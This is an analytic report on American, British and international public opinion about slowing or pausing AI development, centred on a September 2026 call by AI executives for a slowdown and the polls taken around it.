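The Institute for Family Studies came closer to testing messengers by showing voters quotations about AI. Its paper *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 60% agreed with a statement from Pope Leo and 44% with one from Senator Josh Hawley, while one from the investor Marc Andreessen got the least agreement. But each man had said something different, so the figures don't show how much of the agreement was due to the speaker and how much to the words. Separating the two would require attributing the same statement to different speakers at random.

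The July dial tests suggest that AI executives are poor messengers to conservatives. This matters for the September 2026 call for a slowdown because executives made it. In Zaller's theory, people reject messages from sources they don't trust, which would explain the test results.

Twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) concluded in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that he had overstated how much leaders can shape public opinion. Politicians often follow opinions they expect voters to form later. In 1963, for instance, President Kennedy believed voters would punish him for losing South Vietnam, although polls showed no deep public commitment to it. Zaller also took seriously Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. A leader could therefore raise public support for a pause by many points but political support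 by much less.

### Attention that fades

In Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, public interest in a domestic problem passes through five stages:

1. The problem is serious, but only experts or interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is confident that someone can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
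4. They become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and another issue takes its place.
5. Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but usually above its original level.

On Downs's account, public attention would be expected to peak sharply and then partly decline. Pew's surveys on AI show a different pattern for concern, which rose in 2023 and was just as high three years later. But people can remain concerned about something they seldom think about, so attention may still have declined.

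Internet searches are a rough measure of attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the 2023 open letter and other prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. By this measure, extinction had never reached the stage of alarmed discovery, so interest had no peak to fall from. People worried about extinction may have searched for other terms, however.

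Downs thought problems go through the issue-attention cycle when they harm a minority, usually under 15% of the population, their causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves. AI fits the second condition well but not the third, because new systems and incidents keep giving journalists something to report. If AI came to threaten most people's jobs, the harm would no longer be limited to a minority either, and public attention might last.

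The third stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when people realize what sacrifices a solution would require, is the most troublesome for a pause. Most polls describe a pause without its drawbacks, so they may record how people feel before they have thought about them. But Downs also observed that institutions founded at the height of public interest usually survive its decline, so campaigners who accept his account have a reason to seek a permanent regulator while people are paying attention.

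### Demand that falls once policy changes

Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, people ask for more of a policy when there is less of it than they want, and ask for less when the government overshoots. The equation is

R = P* − P

where R is the demand for more policy, P* is the level people prefer and P is the current level. Over time, the change in R equals the change in P* minus the change in P. Demand can therefore rise because people want more or because the government is doing less.

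An invented scale for the strictness of AI rules, from 0 to 100, shows how this works:

| Situation | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few rules | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Congress passes a safety law | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| A serious accident follows | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| The government imposes a very strict pause | 75 | 85 | −10 |

The safety law cuts demand for more regulation from 40 to 15, although people still want the same level of regulation. A pollster who asked only whether the government should do more could mistake the drop for a loss of support. In the last row, people want the rules relaxed, even though they prefer stricter rules than they did at the start.

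Wlezien tested the idea on American public spending. In annual surveys from 1973 to 1991, Americans said whether the government was spending too much, too little or the right amount on defence and on five social areas, including health and education. He subtracted the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little" and compared changes in that difference with changes in the money Congress had approved. When Congress approved more, demand for further increases fell. Nobody had directly measured how much spending people wanted, so for defence he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for the threat they perceived.

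The model applies where policy is clear and the public notices it. AI policy may not meet those conditions, because rules on testing or disclosure are harder to follow than a defence budget. The Quinnipiac and Annenberg questions about whether the government has done too little measure something like R, the public's preference for more or less policy than it has now. An Annenberg analyst quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* treats the answers as demand for regulation that crosses party lines. Part of the gap between the parties could still come from different views of P, the current level of policy, if Democrats believe that a Republican administration regulates less than Republicans think it does.

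The thermostatic model of opinion implies that a milder law could reduce support for a pause, since some supporters may simply want the government to do something. To test this, pollsters would need to ask the same question about a pause before and after a prominent law passes.

### What an article or a talk can do

The most direct experiment on support for a pause, and one of the oldest, dates from April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of existential risks, recruited 300 US residents through Prolific and asked whether AI labs should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the government should impose a moratorium if the labs did not. Participants then read or watched a news item about the dangers of AI from CNN, CNBC, the Economist, Time or Fox News, and answered again.

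| Answer | Labs should pause: before | After | Government should impose it: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 39% | 22% | 35% |
| Maybe | 37% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| No | 39% | 27% | 44% | 31% |

The share answering "yes" rose 15 percentage points on the first question and 13 on the second. The starting figure of 24% is far below the 61% to 69% that YouGov found that month, and the "maybe" option probably explains some of the difference. People's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause also rose, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

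The CNN and CNBC items had the highest "yes" shares afterwards, at 54% each on the question about labs. Both featured an expert arguing for a pause, so hearing about the remedy as well as the danger may matter. But each survey had only 50 participants, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, and chance could explain much of the variation between outlets.

The average increase is too large to be chance, but the study reports no control group. People who see the same question again after reading a warning may guess what answer the researchers expect. One commenter pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that the researchers had not weighted the sample to correct for it. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is true as far as random error is concerned, but a larger sample would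 not have fixed the missing control group or the skewed recruitment.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026, in which Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, produced a smaller shift on a different question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

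Audience members who had heard less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. Among 15 people who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it, and none of the 10 self-described experts did. Yet these groups had started with similar estimates. If familiarity does weaken the effect, each new warning would tend to change fewer people's minds than the last, which could help explain why concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off.

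In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a larger and more careful design. They assigned people to read neutral articles about AI that did or did not describe it in human terms, and found that the wording made little or no difference. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. The researchers asked about topics such as losing control of AI and its effect on society, but not about a pause. Together with the Harvard study, this shows that explicit warnings can change beliefs in one sitting. Only the Existential Risk Observatory's study links such a change to support for a moratorium.

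### Catastrophe or jobs

Campaigners disagree about which danger to emphasise. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications organisations, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, a method called maximum difference scaling.

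Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last overall. The researchers offer three psychological reasons for the weak result on existential risk: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These reasons come from research on other subjects, and the survey did not test them.

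The method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them persuade. The researchers also did not measure anyone's opinion before and after the messages. Their result is therefore compatible with the Existential Risk Observatory's finding that warnings of catastrophe raised support for a pause. A message about extinction might change what people tell a pollster, while a message about jobs might do more to make them sign a petition, though perhaps one for job protection rather than a pause. Even on jobs, people in the researchers' focus groups rarely connected the danger to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

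Campaigners may be able to warn about both extinction and the harms that AI already does, though critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. The script that worked best for Engagious covered both, starting with jobs, children and privacy, then moving to the Hugging Face incident and finally to catastrophe.

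### Opposing arguments and China

In a real campaign, people would also hear from opponents of a pause. Engagious tested a script promising that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe many of its claims. This is mild evidence that optimism alone would not undo the effect of a warning, but opponents have better arguments than those in the script.

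China is probably the most important issue that could move opinion within weeks. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The survey that Swartz describes asked every respondent to choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China, so it can't show how many people changed their answer because of China. A randomised test would mention China to only half of the respondents and compare the two halves' answers.

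### How long a change lasts

The before-and-after results above all measure changes in opinion within a single session. The Existential Risk Observatory reports no later interviews, and neither the Harvard study nor the one by Hou and colleagues followed up with participants. The results therefore don't show whether the changes lasted even a few days.

Zaller's theory gives a reason to expect the effect of reading an article to fade somewhat. If people answer from whatever comes to mind, an article they have just read will influence their answers strongly at first and less once they have read other things. The drop in support in YouGov's polls from 69% to 61% in about a week in April 2023 fits this, though the order of the questions had also changed. But Hou and colleagues note that effects too small to detect after one reading might build up over long exposure.

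Pew's series is compatible with both possibilities. Concern has stayed high since 2023, but Americans have also had three more years of news about AI, so the effect of each story may have faded while new stories kept overall concern steady.

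## The September 2026 call for a slowdown as a test

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Because the call came from a well-known group on a known date, it gave pollsters their best chance to measure how fast opinion on AI reacts. Some people would expect support for a slowdown to rise within days or weeks. Sceptics would expect little change, or a split between the parties.

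Checking either prediction requires two polls from the same pollster that use the same question, one taken shortly before 12 September and one soon after. Most of the polls published that month were one-offs.

### The days before the call

The call came at the end of a week of warnings. An Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety by 9 September, the date of an item linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* names the researcher as Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In the same few days, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its chatbot, Claude, to try to make bioweapons, spy on Ukraine and scam users of dating apps (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

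OpenAI also sounded cautious. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that its chief scientist said no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI published a long policy statement days before Amodei's essay, supporting common international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. Pressure had been building inside AI labs since at least July, when 1,134 employees signed a letter asking the government to create the means to pace development.

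Treasury Secretary Bessent had also ruled out a pause on 8 September, and Stanciuc reports that Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September. A pollster who interviewed people in mid-August and again in late September would therefore have measured the combined effect of a resignation, a misuse scandal, several warnings, two refusals and the call itself.

### Agreement on Saturday, refusal on Sunday

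The first reason Amodei gave in his essay was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He asked for less than a pause, and wrote that even at the slower pace, "Progress will still seem fast". Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, as a supporter.

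ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a proposal for outside evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to adopt. Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. For agreements with China and other rivals, he listed three steps in order of difficulty: banning a few obviously dangerous uses, testing models before release, and setting a speed limit on AI that builds improved versions of itself. He expected the objection about China and replied that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

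On Sunday, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him about the call. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that guardrails were possible, but *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he accused "negative forces" of predicting things that would not happen.

By 16 September the industry was openly divided. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News describes some technology leaders as bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place.

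The president contradicted the leading executives about a day after their call, and hardly any pollster could have interviewed people in that time. Polls from the following weeks measure how people reacted to leaders who disagreed. Under the theory of elite cues, such disagreement should divide the public by party more than it changes overall support.

The executives may also have been poor messengers. In a poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. But a warning can be more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it worked on safety. Some listeners probably took the warning as advertising. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that critics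 have long accused his company of hype and of seeking rules that suit it.

### Nine polls in one month

Several polls reached the public through news reports. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a poll commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in which he was a leading target of the AI industry. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (YouGov) compares new answers with those from 2023.

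| Poll | Dates in 2026 | In the field before 12 September? | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Published before the call | Yes | More than 1,300 likely voters | Bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Poll for Bores's group, in Gold | Between 1 and 15 September | Probably, at least in part | 1,502 registered voters | Pace of AI | Half say too fast |
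| Politico, in Common Dreams | Published by 16 September | Possibly | Americans | Whether AI could destroy humanity | 63% see a real possibility |
| YouGov, on liberals and conservatives | Published mid-September | Possibly | Americans | Concern that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Possibly | Americans | Slowing or stopping AI development | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
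| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | 18–21 September | No | Americans | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times | Published 22 September | Possibly | Adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Probably not | Adults | What AI companies in the US should do about pace (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
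| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | No | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Only the Data for Progress poll certainly ended before the call, and only the Economist/YouGov and AP-NORC polls certainly began after it. These three asked about different things (a bill, the seriousness of AI's risks and the pace of development), so comparing them can't show whether opinion changed after the call.

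Headlines made some poll results sound more dramatic than respondents' answers, and someone who read only the headlines that week could easily have believed that the public had panicked. Three news articles, apparently about the same Politico poll, described its main finding differently. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk". The Common Dreams headline uses the word "fear" for their view that AI could end humanity, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) uses the stronger word "terrified".

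### The questions with an earlier reading

Reuters/Ipsos polling is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. International Business Times reports that 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier, while 11% thought the impact was positive.

If Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on the change is 4.2 points before accounting for weighting, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

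International Business Times adds that 39% was the highest figure since Ipsos began asking the question in March. This is weaker evidence of a shift than it sounds, because if Ipsos asked every month and opinion never moved, the seventh reading would still be the highest about one time in seven. A second high reading in October would have been much stronger evidence.

Even a real rise might have had little to do with the executives. Everything that happened in the week before the call also fell between the two polls, and some respondents may have answered before 12 September.

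Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life, and repeated the question for the September release. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. Quinnipiac described this as "little changed". If the September poll was as precise as the one in March, the margin of error on the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change in the share expecting more harm was somewhere between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3.

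This is the best evidence against a large jump. The figure for the same question had risen by 11 points in the year to March, and another rise of that size would have been obvious. But the two polls were six months apart, so they could have missed opinion softening over the summer and then hardening in September. The question may also be the wrong one, because Amodei and Coxon were warning about losing control of powerful systems, and a person could take that seriously without expecting more harm from AI in their own day-to-day life.

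In the September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. This suggests that weeks of publicity for warnings about rogue agents had not displaced the more familiar fear of human misuse.

YouGov's article on the poll of 18–21 September describes concerns as "rising quickly", which gives more support to the idea of a quick rise. The cause is again unclear, because people who became more worried between August and late September could have been responding to Coxon, the disclosures about Claude, the executives or Trump's refusal.

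### Why 64% after 71% is not a fall

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In May, YouGov had found 71% saying too fast. Someone comparing the two polls could conclude that the call for a slowdown had backfired, or that Trump had changed the public's mind.

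Chance doesn't explain the difference. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points, and if YouGov's was similar, the margin on the gap is about 4.1 points, well short of 7. But the two pollsters' questions and methods also differed. Four pollsters asked about the pace of AI between January and September:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view | Too fast, among those with a view |
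|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The Fox News figures come from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Pew's from *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The "no view" column is the remainder after the other answers, except for Pew, which reports 16% as not sure. The last column is the "too fast" share among people who chose one of the three answers.

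Everyone in YouGov's early May poll gave a view (YouGov, 2026), but about 12% of respondents gave none in its poll three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). That difference alone could explain why the share answering "too fast" fell from 71% to 65%. Among people who gave a view, that share was, if anything, slightly higher in the second poll.

The pollsters' results still differ after people without a view are excluded. AP-NORC and Fox News still have the lowest figures, and they also have the most people saying AI is too slow, at 8% and 6% against 1% or 2% elsewhere. Their wording, answer options or samples probably draw more people to that answer. AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, which might bring the race with China to mind. Fox News polled voters rather than all adults.

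The apparent change depends on which earlier poll is used as the baseline. AP-NORC's 64% is 7 points below YouGov's figure from May, level with Pew's from February, and 5 points above Fox News's from January. The most misleading comparison would be with the poll that Gold describes, in which half of registered voters said AI was moving too fast. Because that poll and AP-NORC's fall on either side of the call, or nearly so, together they would appear to show a rise of about 14 points in a fortnight, which would be no better founded than the 7-point fall.

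### Slowing was popular and stopping less so

The September polls are better evidence of what people wanted than of how much their views had changed. Amodei and the others asked for a slowdown, and slowing was the most popular choice wherever pollsters offered it alongside a halt. In Quinnipiac's question, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The second option is a conditional pause, much like the one in the Data for Progress question.

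Support for a conditional halt was therefore 68% in one September poll and 30% in another. As in the AI Policy Institute's survey, support was much lower when people could choose a milder option. The two samples also differed, and the bill included a new regulator, which many people want for other reasons.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good, while 77% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to slow or stop. But about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents took neither side, and 81% of the rest said slowing would be good. That so many people had no answer, even in a month of heavy coverage, gives some support to the sceptics' view that much of the public has no settled opinion. Quinnipiac asked which of four positions came closest to people's own, which probably drew in many of the undecided.

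Support for rules was higher than for either. Quinnipiac found that 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, while 9% were opposed.

Trump's argument about China had not won over a majority when these polls were taken. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping the United States in front, while 23% prioritized the lead. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Politico asked a harder question, about slowing down and potentially falling behind, and Americans were split.

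None of this made AI a leading political issue. When the poll for Bores's group gave voters a list of 13 issues, AI came last. That result is easier to believe because it goes against the interests of the sponsor, who wants politicians to act on AI. But the interviews may all have taken place before the call, so they can't show whether it made AI more important to voters.

### Whether Republicans followed the president

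The party figures are the clearest sign that the dispute might have had an effect. In early May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. Three weeks later the gap was 5 points (71% and 66%). In AP-NORC's poll, taken about two weeks after Trump's rejection, it was 22 points (76% and 54%).

Democrats in AP-NORC's poll were close to their level in early May, while Republicans were 14 points lower. If about a third of each sample was Republican and the two polls were equally precise, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. An ordinary house effect would tend to lower both parties' figures, though a question that reminds people of rivalry with China could lower only the Republicans'. We would expect this pattern if Republicans had taken their cue from Trump.

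Other evidence suggests the division already existed. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. In YouGov's polling, the gap in concern about AI ending humanity opened because liberals became more worried. Their concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while conservatives' barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov may also have conducted its interviews before Trump spoke.

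The Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September is the only other poll that was certainly taken after the rejection. In it, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is large, but without an August result for the same question, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap was new.

A firm test would have required one pollster to ask the same question in early and late September and report the results by party. It would also have had to separate the effect of Trump's view from that of the executives' view, because Republicans heard both within a day of each other. An experiment that randomly told some respondents about Trump's view, some about the executives' and some about neither would separate the two effects better than any number of ordinary polls.

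Even if Republicans did follow Trump, more than half of them still thought AI was moving too fast. Among all adults, Labow reports that 31% approved of how he was dealing with AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved. Democrats had gained little from this, since 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### No second reading in October or November

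None of these pollsters appears to have published the same questions again in October or November. AP-NORC released its results on 8 October but conducted the interviews in September. The October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post used different question wording from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, so its results can't be used to continue that series.

It is therefore unknown whether any rise in September lasted, or whether the gap between the parties kept growing. The midterm elections in early November would have made later polls harder to interpret anyway, because candidates had spent weeks talking about AI and data centres. Amodei renewed his appeal later that month with proposals for legislation, which gave pollsters another dated event around which to measure opinion.

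Quinnipiac's question about pace would be a good one to repeat because it separates people who want to stop from people who want to slow down. If the next poll is about as precise as March's, the margin of error on the change will be a little over 4 points. The share choosing to stop would have to rise from 30% to about 35% before anyone could be fairly confident that support for a pause had grown.

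## Whether opinion in other countries moved too

American opinion grew more negative about AI in 2023 and, on several measures, again in 2025–26. Nervousness about AI jumped across many countries at about the time ChatGPT appeared, but after that, trends differed between countries. Britain turned against AI at about the same time as the United States, while people in Germany, France and China became more likely to see benefits in AI, at least until 2025.

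All of these are changes in worry or optimism. The large international surveys measure how people feel about AI, whom they trust with it and which uses they accept, so they are only indirect evidence about support for a pause.

### Britain turned before the September warnings

The best British series comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the official statistics agency, which surveys adults it has selected at random. ONS (2026) reports the following:

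| Answer | November 2023 | Previous reading | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits | 26% | 25% (August 2024) | 38% |
| Don't know whether risks or benefits are greater | 12% | 10% (August 2024) | 5% |
| Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% | 20% (August 2025) | 27% |

The agency surveyed 3,510 people in June 2026. If the August 2024 survey was about as large, the margin of error on a change is a little over 2 points before weighting, so the 13-point rise in the first row is far too large to be chance. The fall in "don't know" answers explains at most 5 of those points. On balance, the other 8 came from people who would earlier have said that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

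On the other question, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them fell from 47% to 37% between 2023 and 2026, while the share who agreed barely changed, from 38% to 36%. The change came mostly from undecided people becoming pessimistic.

ONS defines AI for respondents before asking these questions, and it has changed the definition several times. The newer version mentions self-driving vehicles, for example, which the August 2024 version did not. These changes might explain a little of the rise in the first row, but they can't explain the latest rise in the third row, because the definition has stayed the same since August 2025. That rise was 7 points in ten months, or 0.7 points a month, compared with about 0.3 a month over the preceding 21 months. The recent British rate is close to Gallup's 0.7 and Quinnipiac's 1.0 for Americans over roughly the same period,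 though the questions differ.

Ipsos found a similar turn in Britain in two separate surveys. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 29% of Britons were excited by products and services that use AI, down 8 points in a year, and 62% were nervous about them. Ipsos (2026) also asked Britons whether they agreed that AI was having a positive impact on the world. In 2025, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. A year later, 35% agreed and 49% disagreed.

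Some of this unease is older than ChatGPT and broader than AI. In the same Ipsos survey, 62% agreed with the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives", the highest figure since Ipsos first asked in 1997 and about double the figure for 2013. Agreement rose by roughly 2 points a year between 2013 and 2025, then by 7 points in a single year. The statement doesn't mention AI, though AI may well have caused the acceleration.

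Ipsos published those results on 11 September 2026, the day before the AI executives called for a slowdown, and ONS had finished its interviews in June. The shift in British opinion was therefore well under way before the call. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI that September, but worry had been rising for at least a year, so a further increase that month could simply have continued the trend.

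On 10 September, before the executives' call, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. Repeating the question in late September would have been a good test of the call's effect, though not of the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which came before the first poll. Polls taken after the call are less helpful without an earlier figure. In October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants, but that could have been just as true in August.

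An earlier burst of publicity had little effect on what Britons first thought of when AI came up. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, amid many news stories about human extinction. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. Both figures were essentially the same as the last time YouGov had asked. People may still have become more worried about extinction, even if it wasn't their first thought.

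The shift in British opinion also differed from the American one in who was most negative. In the United States, adults under 30 had become much more likely than older adults to think that AI does more harm than good. ONS found no difference between age groups in the share of Britons who thought AI had more risks than benefits, and young Britons were the most likely to expect AI to benefit them (47% of those aged 16 to 29, against 16% of those aged 70 and over). If Britons had simply copied American attitudes, one might expect young people to have led the change in both countries.

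British opinion may have shifted for domestic reasons. The share of adults who named employment as an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% in June 2025 and 54% in June 2026. Some of that increase may be due to AI, but a weak job market could also make people more hostile to any technology that might replace them.

### Whether the British want AI slowed

Researchers at King's College London disagree with campaigners about whether the British want less AI or are only worried about it. Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* quotes Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, as saying that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI". Simperl thinks people are asking for AI to be done better.

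The quotation accompanied the first results of a new survey series. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports on an April survey of 2,000 people in the UK by the polling firm Opinium. Some of the answers fit Simperl's reading. While 43% expected to use AI in the future, 26% did not, and Simperl points out that users know where today's tools fall short.

Other answers fit it badly. Of the respondents, 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 41% were afraid of AI, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The university announced the results under the title *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026). In July, another group at the university published research in which 42% of people said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security (King's College London, *Over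 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026).

None of these figures measures whether people want development to slow. People who avoid chatbots may have no opinion about how fast companies should train new models, and a daily user may think the current ones are good enough and the next ones too dangerous. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. Simperl's reading is a reasonable guess about what British users want from products, but it goes further than the findings Greenberg reports, which mostly concern jobs, learning and the use of AI at work.

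The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg is better evidence because respondents had to choose between policies. British respondents were among those with the strongest preference for safety. That preference is compatible with wanting a slowdown, but some respondents may have thought that good rules could make AI safer without slowing progress.

### A jump in many countries around 2023

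The longest international series on AI is the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey that began in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reproduces the results up to 2025. The share of people across the participating countries who said that products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Ipsos reports an average of 50% for 2026.

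The Ipsos pattern closely resembles Pew's for the United States, where concern jumped by 14 points and then stayed almost flat. The two pollsters asked different questions and used different kinds of sample, so a shared quirk of method probably doesn't explain the similarity. Ipsos changed its set of countries over the years, which could account for a few points of its 13-point jump, but only a drastic change could account for all of it.

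Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed Swiss adults over the same period for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025). They put the same questionnaire to 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and to a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They used quotas for age, gender and language region so that both samples resembled the Swiss population. Respondents considered seven situations in which AI might make or help make a decision, and for each they rated how acceptable it was to use AI and how much control humans should keep.

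The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four of the seven situations.

ChatGPT came out between the two survey rounds. Baumann and colleagues show that AI's share of Swiss news coverage tripled and that Swiss members of parliament raised the subject much more often. They describe the fall in acceptance as associated with the boom in generative AI. Two surveys can't support a stronger claim, because anything else that happened in those 17 months could have contributed.

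Opinion moved unevenly even within Switzerland, where gaps widened between men and women, between people with more and less education, and between language regions. These groups live under the same federal government and gained access to the same chatbots, so a shared event can evidently affect groups in one country by different amounts. Baumann and colleagues warn against generalising from one country to others, because earlier research had found that acceptance of AI varies widely between them.

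### Countries that moved apart afterwards

Averages for 30 or so countries can hide large movements in opposite directions. The country figures in the AI Index and from Ipsos show several:

| Country | Answer | Period | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 2022–25 | +12 |
| France | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 2022–25 | +10 |
| China | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 2022–25 | +9 |
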